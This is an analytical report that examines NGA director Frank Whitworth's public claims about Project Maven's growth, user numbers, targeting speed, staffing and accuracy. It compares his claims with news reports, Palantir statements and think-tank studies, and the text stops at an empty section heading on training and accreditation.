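# Frank Whitworth's Public Claims About Maven's Growth, Users and Operational Use

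## What Maven is and how Whitworth came to speak for it

Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, a career US Navy intelligence officer, directed the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) from June 2022 to November 2025. NGA analyzes imagery and mapping data for the US military and government. It has about 16,000 people, most of them in northern Virginia and St. Louis. In January 2023 it took charge of most of Project Maven, a Pentagon program that uses computer vision, a form of machine learning, to find objects and possible targets in images and video. The Pentagon classifies Maven's budget and says little about where it uses the technology. But Whitworth spoke about Maven at conferences and to reporters, and he became the main public source on how far it had spread and what it did for the forces using it.

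The name Maven refers to two things. NGA Maven is the part the agency runs, mainly the computer vision models. Maven Smart System is Palantir's software platform, which shows the models' output and many other data feeds on one map, where officers can plan operations and work on targets. Whitworth did not always make clear which one he meant, which makes some of his claims hard to judge.

### From drone video to a divided program

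Project Maven began on 26 April 2017, when Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the memo *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)*. Work wanted to turn the Pentagon's mass of data into usable intelligence faster, and he gave the team the narrow first job of helping analysts get through drone video from the campaign against the Islamic State. The team was to label data, buy or build algorithms, find the computing power to run them, and fit the results into existing military programs in 90-day sprints.

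Its chief was a Marine intelligence officer, Colonel Drew Cukor. He told a conference later that year that the team was starting with 38 classes of objects and hoped one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work. He added that AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon", according to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*.

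Cukor and his backers nevertheless intended from the outset to use AI to target people and objects, according to *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare* (2026). It is an excerpt from *Project Maven*, a book for which Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson spent years interviewing the people around Maven. The early software was nowhere near good enough for targeting. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the book, recounts that special operators in Somalia found the first algorithms useless and disconnected them. The models later helped occasionally, but more than half of their detections were still wrong.

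Google, an early contractor, chose not to renew its contract after its employees protested. Palantir's prototype grew into Maven Smart System, which the Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing for targeting in 2020. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the corps used Maven to help pass the Ukrainians the locations of possible targets, as many as 267 in one day. Maven already had this wartime record when NGA and Whitworth took it over.

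The Pentagon was breaking Maven up in the same months. On 25 April 2022 Whitworth's predecessor, Vice Admiral Robert Sharp, announced that NGA would take over Maven's imagery services under the budget request for fiscal year 2023. The transfer covered labeled data, algorithms, testing and "the platform", according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon's flagship AI effort, Project Maven, moves to NGA* (2022). C4ISRNET's *Intelligence agency takes over Project Maven, the Pentagon's signature AI scheme* (2022) was more careful than its own headline and specified that NGA would control "part of" the program. By the count in Manson's book, that part came to five of Maven's eight initiatives. The Pentagon's new Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) handled the text-based work and also paid for the Maven Smart System licenses, as the think tank CSIS explains in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does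 It Do?*

Sources disagree about when the split happened. CSIS and DefenseScoop's *NGA working with combatant commands to integrate 'Maven' AI capabilities into workflows* date it to 2022. NGA gives January 2023, both on its web page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* and in the text of Whitworth's keynote, published in May 2023 (National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, 2023). Both dates can be right if they mark different events. The Pentagon decided on the division and assigned responsibilities in 2022, but when Sharp made his announcement, the under secretary of defense for intelligence, Ronald Moultrie, was still "setting the conditions" for the transfer. NGA began to run its share in January 2023. The later date matters more here because any progress Whitworth credited to his agency's leadership must date from then.

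Ten months later, the agency's part became a program of record, a Pentagon program with its own approved requirements and budget line. Defense Daily (2023) reported that the change took effect on 7 November 2023, after nine months of paperwork that NGA described as equal to more than two years of effort. The Joint Requirements Oversight Council, a senior military panel, had approved the requirements. *Now that Maven is a program of record, NGA looks at LLMs* (Breaking Defense, 2023) reports that Rachael Martin, who directed Maven at NGA, confirmed the date at an industry conference.

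When a reporter asked Whitworth in August 2024 for a concrete example of Maven's use in the field, he answered that the "most important metric" was that Maven had stopped being a project and become a program, according to the Defense Writers Group transcript (2024). Program status shows that the requirements and management passed review, but it doesn't show how often the models are right or whether anybody in the field relies on them. At the time, the status applied only to NGA Maven. Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg ordered in March 2026 that Maven Smart System also become a program of record.

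### One image, from sensor to decision

The easiest way to keep the two Mavens apart is to follow a single satellite picture through them.

Before a new image is taken, experienced analysts go through older ones and mark what is in them, in a format that a model can learn from. Whitworth described this data labeling as an additional tax on the time of people who already have to log their ordinary observations. A model trained on those labels then searches the new image for the same kinds of object.

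In *Remarks as delivered by NGA Director Vice Adm. Frank Whitworth* (2023), Whitworth compared finding these objects with the face check at an airport, where the face fills about 80 percent of the picture. He said the objects NGA looks for fill roughly 0.00002 percent, or one part in five million, and that he had made the figure imprecise so that nobody could work out the resolution of US satellites.

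Inference latency is the time a model takes to process an image and return its results. It depends on computing power as well as on the model. In August 2024 Whitworth conceded that NGA's computing was "still stuck in kind of 2016, 2017". He said that with more models and more detections running on the same machines, the system "starts to slow down".

Maven's models produce detections, each of which marks a possible object. A detection is not a target, and it may mark a truck or just a shadow that looks like one. By May 2023 NGA had begun feeding more than 18 million Maven detections into the software its analysts use to study images, where they could check them. NGA also sends detections to other military platforms, and NGA Maven's role ends roughly there.

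Maven Smart System is one of the systems that receive these detections. Each detection appears as a yellow box on the user's screen, alongside information from sources other than NGA's models, such as radar, intercepted signals, documents and the positions of friendly forces. US Central Command (CENTCOM) is the combatant command for the Middle East, one of several military headquarters that are each responsible for a region or a function such as space. Its Maven installation drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to Manson's reporting as cited by CSIS.

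Somebody still has to decide what the object is. The military calls this positive identification, a judgment, made with stated confidence, that an object is what one thinks it is, such as a combatant rather than a civilian. Analysts use graded terms such as "possible", "probable" and "confirmed". Each has a defined meaning, Whitworth told the Washington AI Network (2023), and the rules of engagement for a campaign normally set how much confidence is required. Once a target meets that standard, a user of Maven Smart System can compare the available aircraft or weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the strike, and watch the result without leaving the platform.

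The human steps can be brief in practice. In Manson's book, an officer describes agreeing with the algorithm in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." A person made each decision, as Whitworth always said a person would, but it is unclear how much thought went into each one.

Whitworth knew the difference between the two systems. In August 2024 he called Maven Smart System "kind of the graphical user interface of NGA Maven" and his own agency "the overall engine for the thing". He was less precise a few months later at the Council on Foreign Relations, whose transcript is titled *Transforming Terrain*. The moderator asked whether Maven was the AI product that NGA brought to computer vision, which would have been a fair description of NGA Maven. Whitworth replied, "It's a graphical user interface and ultimately a decision process," which describes Palantir's platform. Later in the conversation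 he ran the names together as "NGA Maven—Maven Smart System" and attributed the platform's popularity with the combatant commands to its agile code. ExecutiveGov's *Vice Adm. Frank Whitworth on NGA Maven, GEOINT AI* reports that he also credited NGA Maven with the agile interface.

Palantir (2024) also described Maven Smart System as part of NGA's "Maven AI infrastructure" when it announced a contract worth up to $99.8 million to open the platform to the military services. That is technically true, since the platform displays the output of NGA's models, but most of the contract money reported for the platform came from outside NGA. Breaking Defense reported that by May 2025 the CDAO had awarded Palantir $513 million to expand access at the combatant commands and the Army had bought $795 million in licenses, while NGA's own recent contract, mainly to give its analysts access, came to $28 million.

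Whitworth's figures for Maven measure different things. Detections measure NGA's models, while the 20,000 active users he announced in May 2025 are, on CSIS's reading, users of Maven Smart System, which other offices had mostly paid for.

### From doubter to advocate

Whitworth's background in targeting made him hard to impress with Maven. He had spent more than three decades in the field, had run the tracking of movable targets at CENTCOM for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and was the intelligence officer for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before he moved to NGA. His main theme was distinction, the principle in the laws of war that requires forces to tell combatants from civilians. He told the Washington AI Network that a misidentification could end in "a presidential apology".

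Manson describes Whitworth's conversion in her book, part of which ran in WIRED. He challenged Cukor over the steps of the targeting process and over accountability. Targeting starts with a commander's objectives, moves through finding and checking a target, and ends with the strike and the assessment afterwards. Software that speeds up this process could also make it easier to skip a check. Cukor ran Maven only until late 2021, so the confrontation presumably took place before Whitworth had any responsibility for the program.

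Whitworth's own public account is milder. In August 2024 he recalled that when Maven's staff first briefed him as NGA's director, "I asked hard questions mainly about stewardship and return on investment". A reporter who heard only this account would have thought his doubts were about money. Both accounts can be true, since they seem to concern different meetings and different jobs.

He changed his mind quickly, at least in public. In May 2023, four months after the handover, he told his profession's main conference that Maven had contributed to "some of our Nation's most important operations". That November he said he was "energized by Maven being here" and wanted to also use it to help decide what satellites should photograph. He acknowledged to Defense Daily that Congress "just wants us to be the best Maven for the targeting function".

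Manson's book reports that Whitworth said he "started really believing in" Maven, and that he called combatant commanders to promote it. In September 2024 he spoke at a Palantir customer event. Kraus, without naming him, describes a "pointed skeptic" who took over the agency in 2022 and was "fully sold" on the project within a few years.

Whitworth had telephoned commanders to promote Maven, so the enthusiasm he later described among four-star commanders was not independent of his efforts. It may still have been real, and the 18th Airborne Corps had come to rely on Maven before NGA was in charge. The Palantir event raises a similar difficulty because the company had a large stake in Maven. One veteran of the project told Manson that Maven's support had "brought Palantir back to life".

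Manson reports that NGA had its own interests, including its share of the budget and getting credit at a time when some people wanted to move Maven back to the Pentagon. In August 2024 Whitworth was openly asking for more computing power and staff, and a record of success would have helped with both requests. The threat to NGA's role was also real. Feinberg's order of March 2026, four months after Whitworth left, placed oversight of Maven Smart System wholly under the CDAO.

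All of this is a reason to look for support for his statements from people who had less to gain, particularly where he gave a round number or a general assurance, but it doesn't make the statements false.

There is also decent evidence that Whitworth's conversion was sincere. He kept raising the issues he had once raised with Cukor. In the May 2023 keynote he warned against taking humans out of the decision to use force. In August 2024 he announced a pilot scheme to accredit computer vision models, so that commands would know how much testing a model had undergone before choosing it, and he had NGA set up ethics training that ends with a signed pledge. At the Council on Foreign Relations he insisted that accountability stayed with the commander. These measures came from the agency that was promoting Maven, and a pilot scheme is a modest check, but they are what one would expect from a man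 who thought his old objections had answers.

Cukor's view is similar. He told Manson that Whitworth had reasoned his way to his position. Cukor had faced the original challenge himself and had since left the military for a bank, so he had no NGA budget to protect. But as Maven's founder, he has an obvious stake in believing that its best-informed critic was persuaded on the merits.

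## How many people used Maven, and where

Whitworth put the number of Maven users at 20,000 three times in the spring of 2025, and he repeated no other round number as often. He first gave the figure to a reporter in Colorado Springs for Defense Daily's *Maven Adoption Quadruples In Past Year*. That story gives the day only as Wednesday, but Defense Daily's *NATO Acquires Maven For Military Planning And Operations Office* dates the story to 10 April, so he must have spoken on 9 April.

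Whitworth used the number again in written testimony to Congress, *2025 HASC Testimony on National Security Space Programs*. The law firm Akin's *Space Law Regulation and Policy Update* (2025) lists a House Armed Services hearing on 14 May, which is consistent with that testimony. He repeated the number a week later in a speech to his own profession, published by NGA as *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*. That summer, NGA officials gave Manson a somewhat higher figure for her book.

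| Date | Figure | Who gave it | What it covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 April 2025 | About 20,000 users | Whitworth, to Defense Daily | Maven Smart System, as the outlet put it |
| 14 May 2025 | More than 20,000 active users | Whitworth, House testimony | NGA Maven, across more than 35 service and command tools |
| 21 May 2025 | 20,000 active users | Whitworth, keynote | NGA Maven, through more than 35 tools on three security domains |
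| Summer 2025 | Close to 25,000 users | NGA officials, to Manson | Maven |

All four figures came from NGA, so none is an independent check on the others. Whitworth didn't define an "active" user in either the testimony or the keynote's passage on Maven.

### Working back from 20,000

In the keynote, Whitworth said the user base had more than quadrupled since March 2024 and more than doubled since January 2025. With a total of 20,000 active users, this means that by his account Maven had fewer than 5,000 in March 2024 and fewer than 10,000 in January 2025.

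Those figures are upper limits, and he gave no lower ones. He was promoting the program and would presumably have mentioned a tenfold rise if there had been one, so the true figures were probably not far below the limits. But even a modest difference would change the pattern of growth. If Maven had just under 5,000 users in March 2024 and just under 10,000 in January 2025, the number took ten months to double and then less than five to double again, which would mean that growth was speeding up. If it had only 2,500 users in March 2024, the number doubled about every five months throughout, and the pace barely changed.

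The figures also don't fit their dates well. If Maven went from under 10,000 users in January to about 20,000 on 9 April, its user base doubled in little more than three months. At that pace it would have had some 27,000 users by the keynote six weeks later, but Whitworth was still saying 20,000. Growth may have stalled, but more likely he kept using a single count made before April. The summer figure of nearly 25,000 suggests that someone had counted again.

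Part of the rise also came from a contract change. Until June 2024, the Pentagon's deal with Palantir capped the number of people who could use Maven Smart System. A new contract removed the cap at the commands it covered, according to Breaking Defense's *New contract expands Maven AI's users 'from hundreds to thousands' worldwide* (2024). Whitworth told Defense Daily that the growth demonstrated Maven's "popularity". It may well have, but some of the new users could have been waiting for a license.

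According to CSIS, Palantir says Maven's user base has doubled every six months for more than two years.

Working back at that rate from 20,000 users in May 2025 gives about 4,000 in March 2024, which is under Whitworth's limit, and about 12,000 in January 2025, which is over it. If Whitworth and Palantir were counting the same people, Maven's user base grew faster in early 2025 than Palantir's average rate. That is consistent with the average, which covers both slower and faster periods.

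It is unclear whether two Palantir executives were counting the same people when they described Maven's users in 2024. In late May, Shannon Clark told reporters that the new contract would take Maven Smart System "from hundreds to thousands" of users. Months later, Shyam Sankar, the company's chief technology officer, put the number at "tens of thousands" in evidence to the House Armed Services Committee, according to a Reuters story carried by LexisNexis. His written submission, *Statement by Shyam Sankar* (2024), is dated 16 September.

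No single definition of a user fits all these figures. Even if Maven had 999 users in late May and that number doubled every six months, it would have had only about 1,500 by mid-September. Sankar's figure also conflicts with Whitworth's count of fewer than 10,000 users the following January. Sankar may have counted accounts, or everyone entitled to one. He was also urging Congress to provide more money. Whitworth had his own reasons to promote Maven, but his count was more conservative.

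### Which Maven, and what counts as using it

Defense Daily said the 20,000 users were on Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform. Days later, in a report on NATO's purchase of the platform, it called them users of NGA Maven. Whitworth also said "NGA Maven" in his testimony and keynote. Breaking Defense's *AI 'unchained'* (2025) kept his wording but explained that the platform was a separate product.

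Whitworth's prepared keynote is better evidence than Defense Daily's opening, which paraphrases him and quotes only the words "popularity" and "busy". In the keynote he said that people used NGA Maven "through" more than 35 tools belonging to the services and commands. Taken literally, this means the 20,000 users got detections from NGA's models through any of those tools, and only some of them were on Palantir's platform. That would also help explain how Whitworth could imply a few thousand users in March 2024 when Palantir was speaking of hundreds two months later. However, he mixed up the two names often enough that he may not have meant this literally.

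The three security domains are networks cleared for different levels of secrecy. An officer who works on two of them may need an account on each, and Whitworth didn't say whether such a person counted as one user or two.

The meaning of "active" could affect the count more than any of this. CENTCOM had 13,000 Maven accounts but only 2,500 regular users, or 19 percent. If Whitworth's 20,000 were accounts, and other commands resembled CENTCOM, Maven would have had about 3,800 regular users. The word "active" suggests that he had already left out idle accounts, though it could still cover someone who logs in once a quarter. He may have chosen the word deliberately, since in the same keynote he said NGA's website for commercial satellite images had more than 400,000 "users", not "active users".

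US Northern Command and NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack on North America, had 2,000 daily Maven users between them. Daily use is a stricter measure than regular use, so the headquarters defending North America may have relied on Maven about as heavily as the one running operations in the Middle East.

None of these counts shows how many people used the AI. An officer can spend all day on Maven Smart System's maps and reports without looking at a detection. When Manson asked Whitworth how many users relied on the AI detections, he replied that "all the serious people are using the AI". His reply gives no number and can't be checked, because anyone who ignored the detections could be dismissed as not serious. NGA would have been well placed to provide a figure, such as the share of users who opened or confirmed a detection in a given month.

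### Available to every command

Whitworth said in the keynote that NGA Maven was "available to all Services and all Combatant Commands". People sometimes repeat such statements about availability as if they described actual use.

A year earlier, Maven Smart System had been a prototype used by a small group at each of a handful of headquarters. Breaking Defense listed the Joint Staff in the Pentagon, CENTCOM, European Command, Indo-Pacific Command, Northern Command with NORAD, and Transportation Command, which moves troops and supplies. The contract gave the Pentagon options to add others. Clark thought the commands for space and nuclear forces were a logical next step, but she wouldn't speak for the military.

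The Pentagon raised the ceiling on that contract to nearly $1.3 billion in the week of the keynote. *‘Growing demand’ sparks DOD to raise Palantir’s Maven contract* (DefenseScoop, 2025) cites a defense official who said the combatant commands in particular had increased their use of the platform. This supports Whitworth's general claim from outside NGA, but without a figure. The Pentagon wouldn't say which commands or units would get the new licenses, and an Army official said "no acquisition decisions have been made".

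The Marine Corps shows how long the gap between access and use could be. In March 2025 it approved an AI system for battle management to meet an urgent request from one of its main field forces, I Marine Expeditionary Force. It did not buy a general license for Maven Smart System until that August, according to its *Announcement of Maven Smart System Licensing for Marine Corps*. Three months earlier, Whitworth had said that Maven was available to every service. He was speaking of NGA Maven, and some Marines may already have had access through a combatant command, so he wasn't necessarily wrong. But most of the Corps could not have been using the platform at the time.

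Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* reported that by September 2026 all US combatant commands used Maven Smart System for intelligence and operations. Whitworth had left NGA ten months earlier.

### NATO and other allies

Whitworth's figures do not include allies. When describing Maven's users in his testimony and keynote, he mentioned only US services and combatant commands. He also praised NGA's foreign partnerships in the keynote, but his example was an agreement with Bahrain to produce and share mapping data.

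The better evidence comes from NATO, which bought its own version of Maven Smart System. The alliance's communications agency completed the purchase on 25 March 2025, according to NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025). The system is for Allied Command Operations, which plans and runs NATO's military operations. Rozouvan's *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven* (2025) quotes a representative of the command's headquarters, SHAPE, as saying that Maven was already "active and proven across nine different NATO nations". It is unclear whether the United States was one of the nine, or whether Maven's users in the other countries were allied troops or Americans stationed there.

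The rollout took longer than the purchase, which NATO had completed in six months. In August 2025, staff who run the alliance's exercises were still learning the system in Norway, according to *The Joint Warfare Centre Trains to Integrate Maven Smart System* (NATO Joint Warfare Centre, 2025). Janes reported that NATO had installed it at SHAPE in Belgium and at a joint headquarters at Brunssum in the Netherlands. Vice Admiral Morley, who described the installations, said, "We are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us."

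In June 2026 NATO declared its Maven system fully operational. Colonel Arnel David, the US Army officer who directs the alliance's Maven task force, said in an interview for SIGNAL Media's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability* that the system had more than 10,000 users. NATO runs the software on its own servers and controls its own data, so the Pentagon's totals probably don't include these users, though some US officers posted to NATO may be counted in both.

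There is less evidence about Maven's use elsewhere. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a conference in September 2026 that his department was working with the Five Eyes (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and "a few" NATO and Asian allies. Defense One described that work as understanding what the allies need and helping them avoid American mistakes, which falls short of giving them accounts. A foreign army can benefit from Maven without using it, as Ukraine did in 2022 when US officers passed it the locations of possible targets.

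### The 2026 expansion

James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, gave the newest total on 22 September 2026. He said Maven had grown from about 50,000 users in January to more than 100,000, according to Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. He linked the rise to Operation Epic Fury, the US air campaign against Iran, and said the Pentagon was extending Maven to all the commands and the National Guard Bureau.

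These official figures replace an estimate that CSIS had published earlier in the year. CSIS extrapolated from the 20,000 users of May 2025, using Palantir's claim of a doubling every six months, and arrived at roughly 80,000. The method holds up fairly well. At Palantir's rate, 20,000 users in May 2025 would have become about 50,000 in January 2026, which matches Mazol's figure, and about 127,000 by late September. Mazol's "over 100,000" could mean a number that high, but if he meant only slightly over, growth had slowed despite the war. The comparison also assumes that Whitworth's active users of NGA Maven and Mazol's people "using Maven" are the same kind of user.

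Other wartime figures are harder to reconcile. In House testimony in May, Stanley (2026) reported a "four-fold increase in users", without giving a starting point in that passage. Four times January's 50,000 would be 200,000, about double the total that Mazol gave four months later. Stanley may have started from an earlier, lower number, or he may have meant activity. DefenseScoop's *DOD planning to address compute ‘bottleneck’ that could hinder AI proliferation* reports that he told a conference that month that "all network utilization" had risen fourfold.

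*‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*, published by Breaking Defense, reports further measures for the same campaign from a Pentagon spokesperson. Month-to-month use of Maven Smart System rose by 38 percent on unclassified networks and 89 percent on classified ones. Peak daily use of tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes, rose by 4,425 percent, to about 45 times its earlier level. An official could therefore accurately say that Maven's use had grown by 38 percent or 45-fold, depending on the measure. Of these measures, token use comes closest to showing how much the AI itself was used, but it covers language models, not the image detections that Whitworth's agency supplied.

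The Marine Corps has published the most clearly defined count. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some 5,500 Marines used Maven Smart System in the month before an August 2026 meeting on the platform. Unlike Whitworth's, that figure has a time period and counts people who actually used the system. A year earlier, the Corps had bought unlimited access for dozens of units on the military's secret network. From 1 October a broader license covered commands at every level, including the reserves, on any network their members were cleared to use. Each command was to name someone to lead the rollout, according to *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026).

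More Marines will have to use Maven whether or not they want its AI. The Corps has replaced its manual process for situation reports, the routine updates that units send to headquarters, with an application inside the platform. The Pentagon is also adding logistics, supply and budget data. The number of users could now include clerks who open Maven only to file reports, as well as analysts who check possible targets all day.

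## What Whitworth said about speed, staffing and accuracy

The number of users doesn't show whether Maven improved targeting. Whitworth's main evidence of improvement was about speed, and he used the same figure, 80 percent, for two different things.

### The two 80 percents

On 14 May 2025 Whitworth told a House subcommittee in written testimony that NGA Maven had cut "targeting workflow timelines by as much as 80 percent". In his keynote a week later, he repeated most of that sentence but said only that the timelines had fallen "by a substantial amount". He then gave 80 percent as the improvement in the models' inference latency in the year since Maven had become a program of record. He had already used the figure for latency that spring in an interview with The Cipher Brief, a national security news site.

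A drafting error in the testimony may have attached the latency figure to the whole workflow. Both statements could also be true, since "as much as" describes a best case and some unit may have cut its workflow by 80 percent. The latency claim is safer to quote because Whitworth made it twice and said what period it covered.

An 80 percent cut in the model's time can shorten the whole workflow by much less. In an invented example, it takes 100 minutes to get from a new image to a decision. The model takes 10 of them, and people spend the other 90 checking detections, consulting other sources and getting approval. Cutting the model's time by 80 percent brings it down to 2 minutes and the total to 92, a saving of 8 percent. If the model had taken 50 of the 100 minutes, the same improvement would have saved 40 percent. The whole workflow would get 80 percent shorter only if the model had taken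 all 100 minutes.

A workflow can also speed up without the models getting faster. Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in a March 2026 presentation quoted by CSIS that targeting used to run through "about eight or nine systems", with people moving detections between them by hand. Putting that work on one screen saves time. If that explains the speedup, much of the credit would belong to Palantir's platform, although Whitworth credited NGA Maven in his testimony.

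Whitworth gave a percentage for the latency improvement but no times. "Improved 80%" could mean that latency fell by 80 percent, or that the models ran 80 percent faster, which would cut the time per image by only 44 percent. In August 2024 he had complained that Maven was slowing down on old computers. Smith (2025), in *NGA Maven Program Exploring Potential Threat Prediction Using AI*, reports that Whitworth later credited both work on the models and the purchase of enough computing power to keep up with demand. Some of the 80 percent may therefore be a recovery from that slowdown, achieved with better hardware. Users would still have noticed the difference, but faster hardware doesn't make a model identify objects more accurately.

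### Hours to minutes

In both the testimony and the keynote, Whitworth said that one targeting cell had cut the time "from sensing to target engagement" from hours to minutes during a recent exercise. That time covers far more than latency, because it includes human decision-making. Breaking Defense reported the reduction as happening in "exercises", but Whitworth mentioned only one.

He didn't name the unit or the exercise, or say how many hours or minutes. Going from two hours to 24 minutes is a cut of 80 percent, while going from ten hours to ten minutes is a cut of more than 98 percent, so we can't tell whether the figure in his testimony came from this exercise.

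The 18th Airborne Corps has published actual times for something similar. Brigadier General John Cogbill, its deputy commander, told a conference in August 2024 that the corps needed 743 minutes to complete a "digital target pass" in December 2020, according to MeriTalk (2024). This was during its first Scarlet Dragon exercise, a series in which soldiers practice finding targets with AI and sending them to the unit that will fire. By 2024, a pass took less than a minute.

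The improvement is very large, but the baseline is unusual. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* reports that in the 2020 test, an algorithm searched commercial satellite imagery for an inflatable tank sitting in the open on the corps's own base, and the system passed the location to a Marine missile unit. The 743 minutes measure a first attempt at connecting these systems, not how long the Army normally took without AI. The corps then repeated the exercise about every three months, so some of the gain must have come from practice. Neither outlet explains at what point Cogbill started timing.

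### Twenty people and two thousand

On staffing, Whitworth said in the keynote that a team at the 18th Airborne Corps had used NGA Maven and Maven Smart System to "match and even exceed" the time-critical targeting cell of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That cell had more than 2,000 people, and the corps's team had 20.

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), had made the comparison nine months earlier, and Whitworth's wording follows it closely. Probasco wrote that the corps had "demonstrated an ability to match" the 2003 cell with roughly 20 people, and credited Maven Smart System. Whitworth added "exceed" and put his own agency's product first. He may have known of a later exercise, since he said the team had done this "recently", but he didn't cite one.

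Probasco set out to explain how the Army got the platform built, not to test it. The research team interviewed soldiers, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, without attributing quotations to them, and watched one development exercise. Many of the interviewees had worked on the system and had reason to be proud of it. The study doesn't give the number of targets, the time taken or the error rate for either cell, and doesn't define the "performance" that the corps matched.

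Readers have filled that gap differently. CSET's summary calls it "artillery firing efficiency", while Army Times wrote that 20 soldiers had managed "the same workload". If they did, each was about a hundred times as productive as a member of the 2003 cell. Matching that cell's speed on a few practice targets would be a much smaller achievement.

The conditions were also easier than those of the 2003 cell, which worked during an invasion against an enemy who moved and hid. Whitworth had worked on movable targets for that war. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that the work was "one of the hardest things I've ever done" and that such targets were still hard.

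The figure of 20 also leaves out some of the people whose work the team relied on. At least 21 software and AI companies took part in the project, and Probasco's team saw company engineers working beside the soldiers. Other people had labeled the images and trained the models beforehand. The corps probably did need far fewer people in the cell itself, which is valuable to a headquarters that has to deploy quickly, but that doesn't mean 20 people could have run the targeting for the invasion of Iraq.

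In 2026 CSIS still called the comparison the "most striking" public measure of the platform's productivity, and quoted Probasco's study as evidence. Several well-known names are now associated with the claim, but only one published study supports it.

### A thousand decisions an hour

Probasco also wrote that Army leaders hoped to use Maven Smart System to reach a thousand "high-quality decisions" an hour, each one choosing or dismissing a target. In his keynote, Whitworth also presented this as a goal, saying Army leaders were "trying" to reach it, and he didn't claim that any unit had.

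*The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), an investigation by Airwars, a group that tracks civilian deaths, later presented this goal as a current capability. It reported that Maven "is currently able to make 1,000 targeting decisions in an hour" and gave Whitworth as the source. He had described a goal for decisions made by military units, not by the software.

Dismissing a target counts toward the thousand, so the Army wasn't aiming for a thousand strikes an hour. The pace would still be demanding, at one decision every 3.6 seconds, or one every 72 seconds for each member of a 20-person team that shared them equally. The quality of these decisions would depend on how much checking came before them.

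Figures for targets per day come from other people and appeared after Whitworth left. CSIS writes that Maven Smart System helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, ten times what was possible before the platform. GZERO Media (2026), citing Manson, reports that the system could "process" around 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models and 5,000 afterwards.

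These figures count targets processed, not targets struck. CSIS, citing an unnamed NGA official in Manson's book, describes the gains from computer vision and language models as tenfold and fivefold increases in targeting "speed", but the figures measure capacity. A headquarters can process more targets a day by working on more at once, without handling any of them faster. Even 5,000 a day is about 208 an hour, roughly a fifth of the Army's goal if each processed target counts as one decision.

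### Detections and accuracy

NGA's largest numbers for Maven are its counts of detections. Whitworth cited more than 18 million in his May 2023 keynote, and by 2025 the agency had stored about a billion. That is about 55 times as many, but Maven's output didn't necessarily grow that much, because stored detections accumulate unless they are deleted.

More detections can be a bad sign, because a model that mistakes shadows for trucks will produce more detections than a model that doesn't. If a tenth of the billion detections were wrong, NGA would be storing 100 million errors. The total can also count the same object repeatedly, since a truck that satellites photograph on ten different days can produce ten detections.

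Whitworth gave one volume figure that measured people's work. Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA's Whitworth Says* reports that he said analysts had sorted through 40 percent more imagery in a year with the help of computer vision. If the number of analysts and their hours stayed the same, each image took them about 29 percent less time. That is a useful gain, and perhaps more believable than the others because it is smaller. The figure doesn't measure how often the analysts and the models were right.

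A model can miss a tank that is there or mark one that isn't. Recall is the share of real objects that the model finds, and precision is the share of its detections that are correct. As another invented example, suppose a set of images contains 100 tanks. A model that marks 60 of them and nothing else has a recall of 60 percent and a precision of 100 percent. If it also marks 60 trucks as tanks, its recall is still 60 percent but its precision falls to 50 percent. Published results for Maven are seldom labeled as one or the other.

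*U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* summarizes the best-known result, which Bloomberg reported in February 2024. In tests, Maven correctly identified objects about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps. Maven's training data came disproportionately from deserts, and the system did worse in other landscapes.

Terrain greatly affected accuracy. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book, reports that models with a 70 percent success rate in Afghanistan dropped to 30 percent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. Snow in Ukraine and Russian tanks that had lost their turrets also caused problems. But Airwars wrote that accuracy can fall below 30 percent in desert terrain like western Iraq. This is hard to reconcile with training data that favored deserts, and Airwars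 may have applied a figure from another landscape.

None of these results covers the models that NGA was running in 2025, which may well have been better. A model with a low average score can also be useful, even if it makes more mistakes than an analyst, as long as it makes different ones. Kraus recounts an early raid in which an algorithm detected a person hiding in the bushes whom every human screener had missed.

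The people using Maven had reservations. In August 2024 a general who knew Maven Smart System from CENTCOM graded it C+, but that grade was for the platform as a whole and can't be converted into an error rate. Soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps switched algorithms off when they noticed the accuracy slipping, according to Probasco. Cogbill said testers checked the algorithms every 90 days and sent them back to the companies for changes, MeriTalk reports. The Army must therefore have had recent test results, but Cogbill didn't give any.

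Whitworth gave no accuracy figures in either keynote or in the testimony. In 2023 he said that NGA had made target identification more faithful, improved geolocation and refined its testing, and he told Congress much the same in 2025. In his 2025 keynote he said that nothing in targeting was "more vital" than telling combatants from non-combatants. He then said the best way to judge a year was by how quickly the models ran inference, which does not measure how well Maven helps users make that distinction. He may have had a good reason to talk about speed, since accuracy scores could help an enemy learn what Maven fails to see.

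### Training and accreditation

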